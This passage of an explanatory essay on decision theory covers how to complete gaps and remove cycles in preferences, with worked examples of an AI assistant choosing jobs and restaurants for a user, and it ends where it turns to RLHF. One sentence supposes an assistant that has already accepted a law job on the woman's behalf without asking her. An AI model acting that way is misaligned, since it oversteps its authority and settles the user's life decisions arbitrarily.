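Critics reply that an agent that looks ahead can get the same benefit without filling its gaps. If John and David know that they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they can plan to make both swaps, because they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Petersen's rule already excludes keeping the mushroom pizza in this case.

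Wentworth answers that agents usually don't know which offers they will get. Suppose the woman can keep A or exchange it for B, and a coin toss will then decide whether she can exchange B for A+. If she plans to take B and then exchange it for A+ if she can, she ends up with A+ on heads and B on tails. She never gets anything worse than A and sometimes gets something better, so it seems she ought to prefer this plan to keeping A.

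But anyone with gaps who always reasons this way will have cyclic preferences. Suppose B+ is the philosophy job with an extra $1,000, and each coin toss below gives the first job on heads and the second on tails.

- B is better than a toss for B− or A+, because it is better on heads and unranked on tails.
- The toss for B− or A+ is better than A, because it is unranked on heads and better on tails.
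- A is better than a toss for A− or B+, because it is better on heads and unranked on tails.
- The toss for A− or B+ is better than B, because it is unranked on heads and better on tails.

The woman therefore has good reason to reject the general principle, and without it she can keep A without acting against her preferences.

Critics also point out that the benefit of committing in advance depends on which offers are likely. Suppose choosing B would lead to an offer of A+ in half of the cases, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+ in the other half, and the woman can't tell which case she is in. If she chooses A with probability p, her chance of missing the better offer is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing to either career in advance doesn't reduce it.

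### Whether the rule fills the gaps anyway

Even if an agent doesn't commit to filling its gaps, the blocking rule might fill them one decision at a time. Once the woman has exchanged A for B, the rule makes her refuse A−, so she acts from then on as if she preferred B to A−, although she has no such preference.

But the rule doesn't make her act as if she had a complete ranking. Suppose she exchanges A for B, then B for A, and then refuses to exchange A for B+, without knowing in advance which offers will come. The rule allows this because she never takes anything worse than an option she has turned down. No complete ranking fits these choices, because the two exchanges would require A and B to be tied, and refusing B+ rules out a tie, as in the small-improvement test. The rule only excludes the worse versions of each career. After turning down B+, she can no longer accept B, but she can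 still choose either A or B+.

Petersen calls the filling of gaps through repeated choice "trammelling", and argues that it doesn't occur when an agent knows all the offers it might receive. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off, we can predict which it will reach, but this doesn't mean it preferred that one. Some trammelling can occur when unforeseen options appear, but Petersen proves a limit to it. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can rank any two in the same group but no two from different groups, its choice stays open among at least as many options as there are groups.

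Careers don't divide up so neatly, because the woman would prefer law to philosophy if law came with a large enough raise. If she turned down law with such a raise in favour of medicine, which she couldn't rank against it, the rule would make her refuse philosophy too, even if she had no preference between philosophy and medicine. Petersen's limit doesn't apply here, so the rule may fill more of her gaps than his result suggests.

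Wentworth raised a more basic objection in the comments on Petersen's article. An agent that follows the rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. In his view, this fills all of the gaps at the outset. Petersen answers that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same decision again, and that it has no reason to favour one acceptable outcome over another before it chooses. This difference matters for agents that designers train to have gaps. It matters less to the woman if her assistant has already accepted the law job on her behalf. The rule would protect her from a needless loss, but the assistant would still have chosen her career arbitrarily unless it had asked her first.

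### Which violations money pumps count against

Mongin (2012) observes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump works only against cycles of strict preference, and transitivity can fail in other ways. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. If he starts with three lumps, an exploiter can pay him a penny to take two instead, pay him another penny to take one, and then charge him ten cents to get the three-lump cup back. The exploiter can't rely on this scheme when two options are unranked, because a penny may not be enough to make someone swap one for the other.

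For this reason, Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity and for independence both assume completeness. If his argument for completeness fails, neither applies to a person with gaps in her preferences. His argument against cycles of strict preference doesn't need completeness, so it still applies to her. A designer therefore has a reason to remove such cycles from an assistant's objective, but money pumps give no comparable reason to fill the gaps.

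Even where money pumps are a reason to repair an agent's preferences, they don't determine which repair to make. The academic could stop the dean from exploiting her by giving up any one of her three preferences, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over the others. Wentworth and Lorell's contract produces a particular ranking, but which one depends on a coin toss and on which pizzas are on offer. If swaps from mushroom to anchovy were twice as common as swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, instead of half as common, David would always give up his veto and the coin toss would decide whether John gave up his. The committee could then end up with a different ranking, although neither man's tastes had changed. A person with more gaps usually has many more possible completions.

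## Ways of completing a partial ranking

If a person's preferences are transitive, a complete ranking that keeps them all always exists, and usually there are many. Neither her existing preferences nor money pumps determine how to fill the gaps, so a designer who wants a utility function needs a rule for choosing a ranking.

Suppose a woman is choosing among three jobs, each with a score for income and a score for free time.

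| Job | Income | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 70 |
| C | 55 | 50 |

She prefers one job to another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. None of the three jobs beats another in this way, so she leaves every pair unranked.

### Every partial ranking has a completion

Szpilrajn proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* (1930) that any partial ranking can be extended to a complete one that keeps all of its preferences. His theorem covered rankings without ties. Kenneth Arrow and others later showed that it also holds when some options are tied, according to *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (Andrikopoulos, 2017).

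The proof begins by filling a single gap, say by putting B above A. Let B+ be a job the woman prefers to B, and A− a job she likes less than A. Transitivity now requires B and B+ to rank above both A and A−, so we add those preferences too. None of these additions can reverse a preference she already had. If she had preferred A− to B+, for example, she would also have preferred A to B by transitivity, and there would have been no gap between A and B.

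The rest of the proof repeats this step until every pair of options is ranked. This process ends if the number of options is finite. If it is infinite, the theorem guarantees that a complete ranking exists but gives no method for constructing it.

If a partial ranking leaves x and y unranked against each other, one completion puts x above y and another puts y above x. Arrow proved the more general result that if several options are all unranked against each other, we can order them however we like and still extend the partial ranking to a complete one that keeps that order. For example, if a woman has not ranked any of three jobs against each other, there are thirteen ways to order them, allowing ties, and all thirteen are compatible with her existing preferences.

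Her existing preferences can't determine which completion to choose, because every completion keeps all of them by definition. Whoever decides between A and B has to use further information or an assumption.

### Representing gaps with a set of utility functions

Dushnik and Miller proved that a partial ranking consists of exactly the preferences that all its completions share. A few completions are often enough to recover it, and in *Partially Ordered Sets* Dushnik and Miller called the smallest number needed the ranking's dimension. The woman's three jobs need only two, A-C-B by income and B-C-A by free time. These disagree about every pair, so they share no preferences, and she started with none between any two jobs.

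The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a similar result for lotteries in 2004. If a person's preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that she weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when

E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. She prefers p to q if every function ranks p at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. If two functions disagree about which lottery is better, the pair is a gap. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, shows that this works for lotteries with finitely many prizes as long as the possible prizes are finite in number or can be listed one after another, but that it can fail for larger sets.

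Suppose the woman's set contains two functions, the income score and the free-time score. A coin toss between A and B gives her an average of 55 for income and 45 for free time. C scores the same on income and five points higher on free time, so she prefers C to the coin toss, even though she doesn't prefer C to either A or B.

This preference rules out some completions that Szpilrajn's theorem allows. If A and B both ranked above C, independence would require the coin toss to rank above C too. Only seven of the thirteen orders are compatible with independence and her preferences over lotteries. Each of the seven ranks the options by a weighted sum of the two scores, with both weights positive. More generally, when the set contains finitely many functions, any completion that satisfies independence and continuity ranks options by a weighted sum of those functions.

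The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A single utility function is unique except for its zero and unit, but here each function has its own zero and unit. We can double the income scores and leave the free-time scores alone without changing any of the woman's preferences, so her preferences don't determine how many points of free time are worth a point of income.

We can complete the preferences without weights by requiring only one favourable function for a weak preference, instead of unanimity, but the result may not be transitive. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes a model of this kind by Lehrer and Teper, in which the functions differ only in the probabilities they use. If we apply the same idea to the jobs, every missing preference becomes a tie, so all three jobs are tied. Now let A+ be a version of A with scores of 85 and 25. Both functions rank A+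 above A, yet A+ and A are each tied with B, so the completed preferences don't form a ranking.

### Weighted sums

Let w be the weight on income, between 0 and 1, and give free time the remaining weight, 1 − w. The totals are

- A: 80w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 60w
- B: 30w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 40w
- C: 55w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 5w

A beats C when 55w > 30, so when w is above 6/11 (about 0.545). B beats C when 45w < 20, so when w is below 4/9 (about 0.444). C wins when w is between these two values.

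| Weight on income | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 44 | 54 | 52 | B |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 52.5 | C |
| 0.6 | 56 | 46 | 53 | A |

The weight adds an exchange rate that the woman didn't have. At a weight of 0.5, she would give up one point of free time for one point of income, and at 0.6 she would give up one and a half points.

In return, the designer gets a single function that keeps all of her preferences. Robert Aumann looked for such a function in 1962. Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that its main merit is that maximising it never leads to an option the person likes less than another available one. This holds only if both weights are positive. With all the weight on income, A ties with a job that pays the same and offers more free time, so the assistant might pick A even though it is worse. Evren points out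 that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's sets typically contain functions with this flaw, because each function only has to respect weak preferences.

A weighted sum can also rule out options that nothing on the menu beats. If C had only 40 points of free time, it would still be unranked against A and B, but no weight would select it, because it would need a weight below 0.444 to beat A and above 0.545 to beat B. A defender of independence can accept this, since a coin toss between A and B would now be better than C on average. But someone who cares about the spread of outcomes, as Buchak allows, might reasonably take C to avoid the risk of ending up with very little income or free time.

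The main difficulty is that a weight means nothing until someone has fixed the units. If we double the income scores, the jobs become A (160, 20), B (60, 70) and C (110, 50). The income function still ranks every job and every lottery as it did before, but with equal weights the totals are 90 for A, 65 for B and 80 for C, so the winner changes from C to A. The designer would have to lower the weight on income from a half to a third to restore the old ranking. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, because the exchange rate they set between the two scores depends on the units.

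Wang gives an example from the allocation of donor livers in the United States, where Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of possible policies. One policy ranks all patients in the country by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. A larger penalty saves transport time but leaves bigger differences between regions. Once someone has set the penalty, the policy gives a complete ranking of patients whenever a liver arrives. The researchers discarded the policies that were worse than another on every count and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. The weighted sum therefore settles each case automatically, but the remaining policies are still unranked against one another.

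### Normalisation

Designers often try to remove the effect of units by normalising the scores. A common method gives the best available option 100 on each scale and the worst 0, so doubling the original income scores no longer makes any difference. For income, A gets 100, C gets 50 and B gets 0. For free time, B gets 100, C gets 60 and A gets 0. With equal weights, C wins with an average of 55, while A and B get 50 each.

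However, the result now depends on which jobs are available. Suppose the woman receives a fourth offer, D, with an income score of 30 and no free time. D pays no more than any of the others and offers less free time, so she would never take it. But it extends the free-time scale, which now runs from 0 to 70. A's 20 points become about 29 out of 100, and C's 50 become about 71. The averages are about 64 for A, 61 for C and 50 for B, so the recommendation changes from C to A.

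Normalising each menu separately breaks the rule of irrelevant alternatives, which most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects accepted. When only two jobs are available and each is better on one scale, the better job on each scale scores 100 and the other scores 0, so the two jobs tie under equal weights. A and A+ therefore both tie with B, although A+ beats A, so the method does not produce a ranking of the jobs.

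The designer can fix this by using the same endpoints for every menu, such as the lowest and highest scores that any job could have. The choice of endpoints then affects how much each score counts, just as the weights do. If both scales run from 0 to 100, equal weights select C as before. If the income scale runs from 0 to 200, because a few jobs pay that much, every income score is halved. The averages become 30 for A, 42.5 for B and 38.75 for C, so B is selected. The salaries of the highest-paid jobs in the country would therefore affect how much weight the assistant gives to the woman's free time, even if she has no interest in those jobs.

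### Choosing the best worst case

Another rule uses no weights and ranks each job by its lower score, which is 20 for A, 30 for B and 50 for C, so it picks C. But finding the lower score means comparing a job's free-time score with its income score, which requires a common scale. If we double the income scores, the lower scores become 20 for A, 60 for B and 50 for C, and the rule picks B instead.

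The rule makes more sense when a gap comes from uncertain odds, because a person then evaluates every possibility on the same scale. In Bewley's model, someone who puts the chance that the word of the day is a verb between 30% and 50% can't rank the $9-or-$11 and $14-or-$2 gambles. At the worst odds for each gamble, the first averages $9.60 and the second $8, so the rule picks the first. Converting the dollars to cents doesn't change the choice. Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler proposed this kind of cautious completion for Bewley's preferences in 2010.

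The rule still adds caution. Judged by their best cases, the second gamble averages $10.40 and the first $10, so an optimistic rule would pick the second. Both rules are compatible with the person's original preferences between these gambles.

When a gap comes from unsettled tastes, one solution is to convert each function's values into money. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva's cautious expected utility model, which Leonetti notes can be derived from a set of utility functions, finds the sure payment that is as good as a gamble under each function, and values the gamble at the lowest of these payments. Suppose a man knows that the chance of a verb is one third but wavers between a function that counts dollars and one that takes their square root. The $14-or-$2 gamble is worth $10 under the first function and about $8.80 under the second. The other gamble is worth about $9.67 and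 $9.64, so its lowest payment is higher and the model ranks it first. Rescaling either function would not change the payments. This method doesn't help with the jobs, because a function that counts only free time doesn't assign a value to money.

The worst-case rule also fails to preserve some of the preferences it is supposed to complete. If A's income score rises from 80 to 90, its lower score is still 20, so the rule ties the two versions even though the woman prefers the better-paid one. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) reports a similar conflict between caution and strict preference in a broad class of models with gaps. A designer could apply the woman's existing preferences first and use the worst score only for the remaining pairs. But a job with an income score of 20 and a free-time score of 100 would then tie with both versions of A, which breaks transitivity. Breaking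 ties by the higher score would restore transitivity, but if the scores can vary continuously, no utility function can represent the resulting ranking.

The rule completes the ranking, but it also violates independence when the options include lotteries. It ranks B above A, so independence requires a coin toss between them to rank below B. But the toss has average scores of 55 and 45, and its lower score of 45 is better than B's 30, so the rule ranks the toss above both jobs. The assistant's choices therefore can't be represented as maximising expected utility.

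### Keeping the status quo

Bewley's own solution leaves the gaps in place. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, he assumes that a person accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. The woman therefore keeps whichever of jobs A, B and C she already has. The rule uses only her existing preferences, so it needs no weights and doesn't depend on the units. It also protects her from the simple money pump for gaps, because she refuses the first exchange.

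This caution can make her miss an improvement, since she would also refuse B when it was a step towards A+. And two women with identical preferences would stay in different jobs just because they started in different ones. If the status quo is unemployment, with an income score of 0 and a free-time score of 100, she would turn down all three jobs under this rule, because each would reduce her free time. An assistant might do better to treat the most recent offer as the default, but then whoever makes the offers can influence where she ends up.

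The rule also doesn't produce a complete ranking. A woman with job C would refuse A+, and if she had job A, she would refuse C. If we read these refusals as weak preferences, C is at least as good as A+ and A is at least as good as C, so A is at least as good as A+. But she prefers A+ to A. The rule therefore determines what the assistant does in each situation, but doesn't give it a utility function to maximise.

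### Choosing at random

An assistant could also toss a coin. This treats A and B equally and doesn't require anyone to claim that one is better. Before the draw, however, the woman prefers C to a coin toss between A and B, and also to an equal chance of all three jobs, which averages 55 for income and about 47 for free time. After the draw, she doesn't prefer C to whichever job she got.

If we draw the weight at random instead of the job, each job's chance of winning again depends on the units of the scores. When every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, A wins about 45% of the time, B 44% and C 10%. If we double the income scores, A wins about 63% of the time, B 29% and C 9%.

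Evren notes that random choice between unranked options can make a person's behaviour look intransitive. An assistant that tossed a new coin for each offer could exchange A for B and then B for A−, a slightly worse version of A. It can avoid this by drawing a complete ranking once and keeping to it, but it would then act on preferences that came from the draw.

How appropriate a random choice is depends on the stakes. Wang considers it entirely appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. It seems much less fitting for Sartre's student, who had to decide whether to join the Free French or stay with his mother. Wang also argues that randomising partly releases an agent from accountability, because it breaks the causal link between the agent's internal states and its choice.

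### Asking the person

The remaining option is to ask the woman, but the assistant can't tell when to ask if it has already merged the two scores into one. Wang suggests giving an AI agent several reward functions with slightly different weights, and treating a choice as settled only when they all agree. With weights on income of 0.4 and 0.6, one function picks B and the other picks A, so the assistant would consult her. With weights of 0.45 and 0.54, both pick C, so it would go ahead without asking. Wang doesn't claim that engineers can readily build this, and someone still has to decide which weights to include. If the range is narrow, the assistant will fill most of the gaps in her ranking without consulting her.

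Her answers can also settle comparisons she wasn't asked about. Suppose she says she prefers C to A. If her preferences satisfy independence, the weight on income must be below 0.545, so she should also refuse to give up 30 points of free time for 25 more points of income. For instance, she should prefer a job that scores 35 for income and 70 for free time to one that scores 60 and 40. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that reason this way. They start with a class of possible models of the person's preferences, discard those that conflict with her answers, and conclude that she prefers one option to another only when all the remaining models agree. This fills only some of the gaps, and any false assumption built into the models carries over to the conclusions. Many people's choices violate independence, for example.

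The answer may also depend on how the assistant asks. In the beach experiment that Cailloux and Destercke report, 104 people chose directly between a full clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000, and 48% chose the full clean-up. Only 12% of the 170 answers to the matching task implied a preference for the full clean-up. The assistant might therefore arrive at a different weight if it asked the woman to choose between A and C than if it asked how much A would have to pay to match C.

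Sometimes there is no time to ask people what they prefer. A self-driving car may face many choices between unranked ways of distributing risk, and Wang points out that handing each of them to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could be dangerous. There is more time when choosing a career, and the woman may form a preference as she thinks it over, which the assistant can then act on. If she still can't rank the jobs, the assistant can leave the decision to her, but it has no complete ranking to maximise.

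## Ways of removing cycles from a ranking

To remove a cycle, a designer has to overrule or set aside at least one of a person's preferences, whereas filling a gap only adds to them.

Suppose a woman's assistant books her lunch at one of three restaurants, X, Y and Z. For each pair of restaurants, it has a record of 20 choices she made between them.

| Pair | Her choices | Majority |
|---|---|---|
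| X or Y | X 11 times, Y 9 times | X, 55% |
| Y or Z | Y 12 times, Z 8 times | Y, 60% |
| Z or X | Z 18 times, X twice | Z, 90% |

Her majority choices form a cycle, which could be real or noise. Someone who chose between X and Y by tossing a fair coin would pick X at least 11 times in about 41% of such sets.

### Overruling as few choices as possible

The assistant could look for the ranking that reverses the fewest of her three majority preferences, but X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y tie because each reverses only one. Counting individual choices breaks the tie in favor of Y-Z-X, which conflicts with the fewest of her 60 choices. It conflicts with 11 choices of X over Y, 8 of Z over Y and 2 of X over Z, for a total of 21.

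| Ranking | Choices it conflicts with |
|---|---|
| Y, Z, X | 11 + 8 + 2 = 21 |
| Z, X, Y | 9 + 12 + 2 = 23 |
| Z, Y, X | 11 + 12 + 2 = 25 |
| X, Y, Z | 9 + 8 + 18 = 35 |
| Y, X, Z | 11 + 8 + 18 = 37 |
| X, Z, Y | 9 + 12 + 18 = 39 |

Voting theorists call this Kemeny's rule. Every ranking conflicts with at least 19 of her choices, because she went against her own majority preference 9, 8 and 2 times across the three pairs. Reversing a majority preference adds conflicts equal to its margin, which is 2 for X over Y, 4 for Y over Z and 16 for Z over X. The rule therefore reverses X over Y, which puts Y first, and the assistant books Y.

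With more options, reversing the weakest link of each cycle can differ from overruling the fewest choices, as Kemeny's rule does. Suppose someone ranks Tversky's five lotteries from a to e and chooses the higher-ranked one 60% of the time, except that 65% of the time she chooses e over a. Her preference for e over a is the strongest link in each three-step cycle, but keeping it would require reversing three of the 60% majorities. Kemeny's rule therefore reverses this preference and keeps the other nine.

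Both versions treat frequency as information and narrow majorities as likely errors. However, a frequent choice needn't reflect a strong preference. The woman might choose Z over X on most days because Z is slightly closer, but pay only 50p to keep that choice. If she would pay £1 to have Y instead of Z and £3 to have X instead of Y, her weakest preference in money terms is Z over X. Reversing it gives X-Y-Z, so X moves from last place in Y-Z-X to first.

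Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, extend the count to menus of any size. For each choice, their swaps index counts the options on the menu that a candidate ranking places above the one the person took. In symbols, it finds the ranking P that minimises

the sum over all menus A and choices a of f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a),

where f(A, a) is the share of the data in which she faced menu A and took a. With pairs only, each contrary choice counts once, so the answer is again Y-Z-X. Now suppose the woman has also chosen X from all three restaurants on three occasions. Y-Z-X puts two restaurants above X, so its total rises by 6 to 27. Z-X-Y puts only one above X, so its total rises by 3 to 26, and it becomes the best ranking. An older index by Houtman and Maks counts every contrary choice once, however bad the choice was, and would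 still select Y-Z-X by 24 to 26.

The main argument for the swaps index is that it can recover a true ranking from noisy choices. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that it does so if the person chooses the better of any two options more often than the worse, counting every menu that contains both. Common models of random error, slips and costly self-control all meet this condition. But no ranking meets it when every menu is a pair and the majority choices form a cycle. The result therefore applies to the woman only if her 60 choices are unrepresentative of her usual behaviour, for example because she would choose Y over X more than half the time in a longer record.

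The guarantee can also fail without a cycle. If Y is her favourite but she often forgets about it, she may choose it less often than restaurants she likes less. For such cases, Apesteguia and Ballester suggest a version of the index that treats some options differently from others, but the designer then needs to know which options she overlooks. Lu and Netzer extend the index to ordinary consumer spending and find the same limitation, since only some models of imperfect choice meet the required condition.

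The minimum of the index also measures how far to trust the ranking. For the woman's choices from pairs, it is 21/60, or 0.35, whereas tossing a coin for each choice would give about 0.5 in a long record. Most of the 0.35 arises because she did not always choose the same option from a given pair, which accounts for 19 of the 21 conflicts. Breaking the cycle adds only the other two.

### Ranking by average win rate

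The assistant could instead rank each restaurant by how often she chooses it, averaged over the other two.

- X: (55% + 10%) / 2 = 32.5%
- Y: (45% + 60%) / 2 = 52.5%
- Z: (90% + 40%) / 2 = 65%

This puts Z first, although she usually chooses Y over Z. The ranking Z-Y-X reverses two of her three majority preferences. The method corresponds to the voting rule that Borda proposed in the 18th century. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same order when every pair is compared equally often.

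Averaging counts the size of every majority, including majorities over options that nobody would recommend. Z comes first because it beats X, the restaurant with the lowest average, by so much. A defender can reply that her choice of Z over X is her clearest preference in the record. But the result also depends on which other restaurants are listed. Suppose Z opens three more branches, and she treats each one like the original and chooses equally often between any two branches. Z's average falls to (90 + 40 + 50 + 50 + 50) / 5 = 56%, while Y's rises to (45 + 4 × 60) / 5 = 57%. Y now ranks first, although her opinion of Z hasn't changed.

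Kemeny's rule has the same weakness. If X opens two more branches, reversing her preference for X over Y means overruling three majorities with a combined margin of 6. Reversing her preference for Y over Z still means overruling a margin of only 4, so the rule now puts Z first instead of Y.

### Keeping only unproblematic comparisons

The methods so far always produce a complete ranking. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, proposes keeping only the preferences that no third option calls into question. Suppose a person weakly prefers x to y. The transitive core keeps this preference if two conditions hold for every other option z:

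- If she weakly prefers z to x, she also weakly prefers z to y.
- If she weakly prefers y to z, she also weakly prefers x to z.

If we count the woman's majority choices as her preferences, the core excludes her preference for X over Y because she prefers Z to X but not to Y. It excludes the other two preferences for the same reason, which removes the cycle but leaves all three pairs of restaurants unranked.

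Nishimura shows that the core is the only method that satisfies six conditions, one of which is that the names of the options make no difference. Without names or frequencies, there is no way to distinguish the three links of the cycle, so a method that kept one would have to keep all three. The core removes all three because keeping them would leave the cycle in place.

In larger sets, the core can single out the most troublesome preferences. For the person who ranks Tversky's lotteries in order from a to e, except that she prefers e to a, it keeps b over c, b over d and c over d, and leaves a and e unranked against everything. It drops seven of her ten preferences but reverses none, whereas Kemeny's rule keeps nine and reverses one. The core also retains a clear winner, so if the woman preferred a fourth restaurant to X, Y and Z, it would put that restaurant first and leave only the other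 three unranked against one another.

The core ignores how often a person chooses each option. Nishimura treats someone who sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other as indifferent between them. By that standard, the woman is indifferent between every pair, even Z and X, where she chose Z 18 times out of 20, so the core ranks all three restaurants as equal. If the designer first replaces her choices with majorities, the core instead leaves all three pairs unranked.

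The method works best when the inconsistency comes from differences too small to notice. The coffee drinker, for example, can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but prefers three to one. The core ranks three lumps above two and two above one. It treats his ties as errors and corrects each one by comparing both tied cups with the remaining cup. Three lumps rank above two because he prefers three to one but can't tell two from one.

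But gaps recorded as ties can produce the same pattern. Suppose the woman choosing a career prefers law with an extra $1,000 to law without it, and the record shows her as indifferent between philosophy and each law job. With only these three options, the core places philosophy between the two law jobs, filling her gaps with preferences she doesn't have. Nishimura notes that the method assumes complete preferences and describes the incomplete case as an open question.

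Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, look for the largest transitive part of a person's preferences that also satisfies independence. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, keep the cycle beside a consistent ranking. They describe a person by two relations, one for the comparisons she finds easy, which may have gaps, and one for her choices from pairs, which may have cycles. The two must fit together, so if the woman found it easy to prefer Z to X and chose X over Y, she would also have to choose Z over Y. She usually doesn't, so even Z over X, her most frequent choice, can't count as an easy comparison.

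### Never overruling a choice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) call x unambiguously chosen over y if a person never chooses y when x is available. They use this criterion to avoid deciding which choices reflect what the person really wants. The woman has chosen each restaurant at least twice over each of the others, so this criterion ranks none of them.

The criterion is more informative if her choices don't vary. Suppose she always chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. If we only know her choices from pairs, the criterion still gives a cycle, so for each restaurant another is unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel prove that cycles disappear once we also know what she would choose from every larger menu, which here is only the menu of all three.

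- If she takes Y, she has chosen Y when X was available. X is no longer unambiguously better than Y, and Y over Z and Z over X remain.
- If she takes Z, Y over Z drops out and leaves Z over X and X over Y.
- If she takes X, Z over X drops out and leaves X over Y and Y over Z.

In each case, the criterion drops the one preference that conflicts with her choice from the full menu. It never counts an option she chose from a menu as a mistake for that menu, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion with this property ranks more pairs of options.

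A drawback of Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is that a single choice can matter as much as many. In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester, a man chooses X over Y 49 times, Y over Z 49 times, Z over X once, and Y from all three once. The swaps index selects the ranking X-Y-Z, which conflicts with only two of his 100 choices. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion instead puts Z above X, because he has never chosen X when Z was available.

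This approach uses more information about context than the others do. Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from the conditions of choice, such as the order of a list, the default or the time of day. If the woman chooses X over Y only when X is at the top of the screen, her choices conflict across conditions and the pair stays unranked. A designer can settle some conflicts by discarding choices made under a misunderstanding. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of an American visitor to Britain who looks the wrong way and steps in front of a car. His choice doesn't show that he wanted to do so, because he hadn't noticed the car coming. Outside such cases, the criterion treats inconsistent choices as real ambiguity instead of error.

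### Mixing the options

The last method treats the cycle as information and gives each restaurant a probability instead of a rank. These probabilities form a maximal lottery, which no single restaurant or other lottery beats on average. We can find it by imagining a game in which two players each name a restaurant, and the player whose restaurant the woman prefers wins the margin of that preference. The margins are 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 for X over Y, 0.20 for Y over Z and 0.80 for Z over X.

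Let x, y and z be the lottery's probabilities. The game treats both players alike, so its value is zero. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) notes that every option the lottery uses must score zero against the lottery.

- X scores 0.10y − 0.80z = 0, so y = 8z.
- Y scores 0.20z − 0.10x = 0, so x = 2z.
- Z scores 0.80x − 0.20y = 0, which the other two equations already guarantee.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so z is 1/11, x is 2/11 and y is 8/11. The lottery picks Y about 73% of the time, X 18% and Z 9%. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) formulates the game in terms of win shares, which makes the game's value one half. For example, X's average share against the lottery is (2 × 50% + 8 × 55% + 1 × 10%) / 11 = 50%.

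The lottery therefore picks Z least often, even though Z has the highest average win rate. Z's average is high because it easily beats X, but the lottery rarely picks X, and Z usually loses to Y. If she chose Z over X every time, Z's average would rise from 65% to 70%, but its share of the lottery would fall from 9% to about 8%.

Each margin is a strength of preference v(x, y) of the kind economists use to represent cycles, so the method can find an answer without overruling any of her majorities. However, it doesn't produce a ranking. The assistant learns how often to book each restaurant but still has no utility function. Whichever restaurant the lottery picks, there is another she would usually have chosen over it.

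Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) give the strongest argument for using maximal lotteries in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. They prove that, among voting methods that allow lotteries, only maximal lotteries meet two requirements. The first is that if two groups of voters would each accept the same lottery, the combined group must accept it too. The second is that adding near-copies of an option must not change the probabilities of the others. For example, if Z opens three more branches, all of its branches share its 9%, and the probabilities of X and Y stay the same. No method that excludes lotteries meets both requirements.

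To apply the theorem to one person, we treat her separate choices as votes. The analogy isn't exact, because the theorem assumes that each voter has a consistent ranking. The woman's shares give 0.55 + 0.60 − 0.10 = 1.05, slightly above the triangle inequality's limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings could produce exactly these shares. We can still do the calculation, but the theorem no longer directly justifies it.

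The lottery is more acceptable for decisions that come up often. Brandl and colleagues think it would be highly controversial in a presidential election but suitable for coworkers deciding where to have lunch. They also point out that the probabilities can serve as shares. Over eleven lunches, the assistant could book Y eight times, X twice and Z once instead of drawing at random, but it couldn't divide up a career this way.

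### When the methods agree, and what could decide between them

The methods agree more often if one option beats each of the others. Suppose the assistant discovers that on four of the days she chose X over Y, a website wrongly listed Y as closed. Without those choices, Y leads X 9 to 7 and the cycle disappears. Kemeny's rule and the transitive core of her majority choices both rank Y first, then Z, then X, and the maximal lottery picks Y every time. Z still has the highest average win rate, at 65% to Y's 58%. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion still doesn't rank any of the restaurants, because she has chosen each one over each of the others at least twice.

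Such winners are common in elections. Brandl and colleagues cite a simulation with 15 voters in which one option beat all the others in 98% of cases with three options and 59% of cases with fifty. Each simulated voter had a consistent ranking, so these figures may not apply to a single person's choices.

If there is no such winner, the obvious next step is to collect more choices from the weakest pair, but it takes about 400 to distinguish a 55% preference from a coin toss with reasonable confidence. Response times could help sooner. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' test could confirm that she really prefers X to Y, which would count against reversing that link. It could not show that she prefers Y, because the test requires the preferred option to lead at every time limit, and X leads 11 to 9 at the longest. If the test did not confirm that she prefers X, the case for Y-Z-X would be somewhat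 stronger, though still uncertain.

None of this helps if all three preferences are real. The assistant could then ask how much she would pay for each swap, or which of the three restaurants she would choose if offered them all at once. It would still have to decide whether money, frequency or the choice from all three matters most. It could ask her that too, but Bernheim and Rangel regard a choice between choices as just another choice, which may conflict with the rest. Giving it priority needs its own justification, and asking her for one would only produce another such choice.

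## What training on human comparisons does with gaps and cycles

An assistant with a single user can ask her how to settle a conflict between her choices, but developers who train a language model usually can't, because they work with short comparisons from many annotators. Their standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a statistical model to these comparisons, which fills gaps and breaks cycles as a side effect.

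### From a comparison to a score

RLHF has three steps.

1. The language model writes two answers to a prompt, and an annotator picks the one she prefers.
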